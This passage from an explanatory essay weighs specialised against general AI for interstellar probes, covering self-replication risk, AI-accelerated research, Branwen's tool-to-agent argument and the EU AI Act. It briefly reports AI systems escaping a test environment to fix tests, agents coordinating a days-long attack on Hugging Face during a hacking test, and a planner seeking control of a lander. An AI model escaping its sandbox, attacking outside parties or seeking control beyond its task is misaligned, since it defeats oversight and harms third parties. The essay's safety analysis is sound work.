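Distance protects people on Earth from a faulty probe at Alpha Centauri, though it would not protect any life the probe found there. But Hein and Baxter suggest that an AI could explore a star system and then transmit a copy of itself back to the solar system. Engineers would receive a program that had been altering itself, unmonitored, for years. They could run it on an isolated computer, but it would be simpler not to request the copy. Hein and Baxter describe an alternative in which the probe sends back a *world model*, a simulation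 of the star system that people could explore virtually. Engineers could design the simulation to hold the probe's knowledge without its goals.

### Copying without intelligence

Replication needs even less intelligence than resistance. Short programs called quines print an exact copy of their own code. Hein and Baxter describe how physical replication could work in theory, using two machines. One copies the instructions and the other follows them to build a new copy of both machines, and neither has to understand what it is doing.

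Real self-replicating probes would be far more complicated, and their software would have to adapt the design to the materials at each star. However, engineers could reduce the need for judgement by choosing methods that work almost anywhere. Sintering, which heats a powder until its grains stick together, suits many kinds of soil. Purer metals need a separate process for each type. A crude, highly specialised replicator might therefore still be able to spread if it needed only sintered parts.

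Barlow thought that limiting the intelligence of such probes might be desirable, but a simple replicator can still get out of control if its instructions for stopping fail. Suppose that every probe makes one copy of itself in each generation, and that one copy in a million loses the rule that tells it when to stop. After 20 generations there are 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, probes. The chance that at least one copy has lost the rule is

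1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,048,575 ≈ 0.65

or 65 per cent. That probe's descendants would also lack the rule, so they would go on multiplying after the others had stopped. If every new probe checked its code before starting up, and the check caught 999 errors in every 1,000, the chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. It would rise again with each further generation.

Hein and Baxter also mention a mathematical proof that machines could produce descendants that get better at proving theorems with each generation. If engineers ever built such a line, the later machines might have abilities that nobody had tested in the first. Replication could therefore lead to broader abilities, even though it doesn't require them.

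### AI that speeds up AI research

Many researchers worry that AI could improve AI, and that the improved systems would do the same work faster. They call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. Aguirre expects one to become likely once AI systems match human researchers at AI research. Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general agent, because research consists of many tasks that specialised tools could automate one by one. One tool might design chips, another might write training code and a third might select data, and each would help people build better versions of all three.

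A standard formula from computing shows how far this could go. If tools take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

If 90 per cent of the work is automated and done 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. With 99 per cent automated, it goes about 50 times as fast. The last few tasks limit the overall speed because people still do them at human speed. These tasks probably include deciding which experiments are worth running, which is also the hardest part of the Philosopher's job to reduce to a specialised program. So specialised tools could speed up AI research a great deal, but a runaway may need either general ability or some way to divide up the final tasks as well.

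For probes, this danger is mostly indirect. A rover that schedules its own day contributes nothing to AI research. But a space agency that wanted a Philosopher would have a reason to fund research that leads to more general systems, and those systems could also be used on Earth.

### Whether specialised machines stay specialised

The case for specialised AI also assumes that people will keep it specialised. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives a reason to doubt a related assumption, that tool AIs will remain tools. A *tool AI*, in his terms, only provides information, such as a classification or a prediction, and people approve and carry out every action. An *agent AI* acts for itself. Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents, so there will be pressure to turn tools into agents.

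His reason is that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems." In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour based on the rewards that follow. Even identifying a rock involves actions of a kind, such as choosing where to look more closely and when to stop. Unlike a tool, which has to work with whatever data people give it, an agent can learn to make these choices well and seek out the data it most needs.

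Mission planners feel this pressure more than most people because approval takes so long to reach a probe. If a lander on Europa needed permission for each of 20 steps in a drilling operation, the signals alone would spend about a day travelling back and forth. For a probe at Alpha Centauri, they would spend more than 160 years.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another route. When people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal, it looks for the best use of everything they have, including the tool itself. A planning program asked how to learn the most about Europa might recommend that people give it control of the lander, but only if it counts itself among the available resources. A general-purpose model could easily propose this, but a scheduler that arranges 50 fixed activities could not.

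Training might also push in this direction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. The page also says that companies deliberately build agents because customers want them.

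Drexler expects less pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI, because he argues that competition gives people little incentive to do so. He treats agents as one kind of product among many, and in design work he regards human oversight as a source of value rather than a hindrance. He does not dismiss the dangers of agents. In a later passage, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says of these concerns that "their importance is assumed, not debated."

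Experience on Mars fits both positions. NASA let the On Board Planner control when Perseverance does things because fixed schedules wasted time and energy, which is the kind of pressure Branwen describes. People kept control over which activities matter most, as Drexler would expect. They could do so with little loss because decisions about priorities can wait a day. At another star, even a strategic decision might not be able to wait for a reply from Earth, so Drexler's argument is weaker there.

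Branwen's argument is mainly about autonomy, though, and a drilling system that needs no permission can still only drill. Specialised software becomes broader when people add new tasks to it or replace it with a general model. Replacing it is more tempting now that the same model can help with emails and plan a rover's route. A general system keeps its broad abilities even when its assignment is narrow. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents were working on a test of hacking skills when they coordinated an attack lasting several days on the AI company Hugging Face.

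A lander with a general model on board would therefore need restrictions on its actions, such as those a layered design provides, in addition to its instructions. The risk is smaller with software that has only learned to recognise ice, because it can do little else if its instructions fail.

Combining many specialised programs can also produce a broad system. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend such combinations, and Drexler treats general intelligence as something a whole collection of services can have. Testing each program separately would not be enough, because the programs can also interact. Ten programs can form 45 pairs and 50 can form 1,225, not counting larger groups. Drexler says the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging among services need further study. Planners who want the safety of specialised AI should therefore look at what the whole probe can do, including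 the program that coordinates the rest.

### How European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, places some legal duties on general-purpose models because of their generality and others on high-risk systems because of their use.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Developers must document such a model and publish a summary of its training content, whatever their customers do with it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, among other duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

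Under the EU's AI Act, a highly specialised system can still be high-risk. A program that only sorts job applications counts as high-risk because its mistakes can damage people's lives, and a program that helps to run an electricity supply can count too. If a company uses a general-purpose model for such a purpose, the duties for general-purpose models and those for high-risk systems may both apply. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

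This division matches the table of dangers fairly well. Rules based on use can deal with errors and bad goals in specialised systems, which rules for general models would miss. Rules based on generality can apply to a model before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. Aguirre objects that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies and does not forbid the development of AGI. The Act also has no separate category for systems that combine generality with high autonomy. This combination worries him most when the system is also highly capable.

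The Act would probably not cover a scientific probe, because it exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. Similar rules would be hard to write for distant missions anyway. The Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt a high-risk system while it is in use. At another star, this requirement would meet the same obstacle as the ECSS rule that controllers must be able to switch off each autonomous function.
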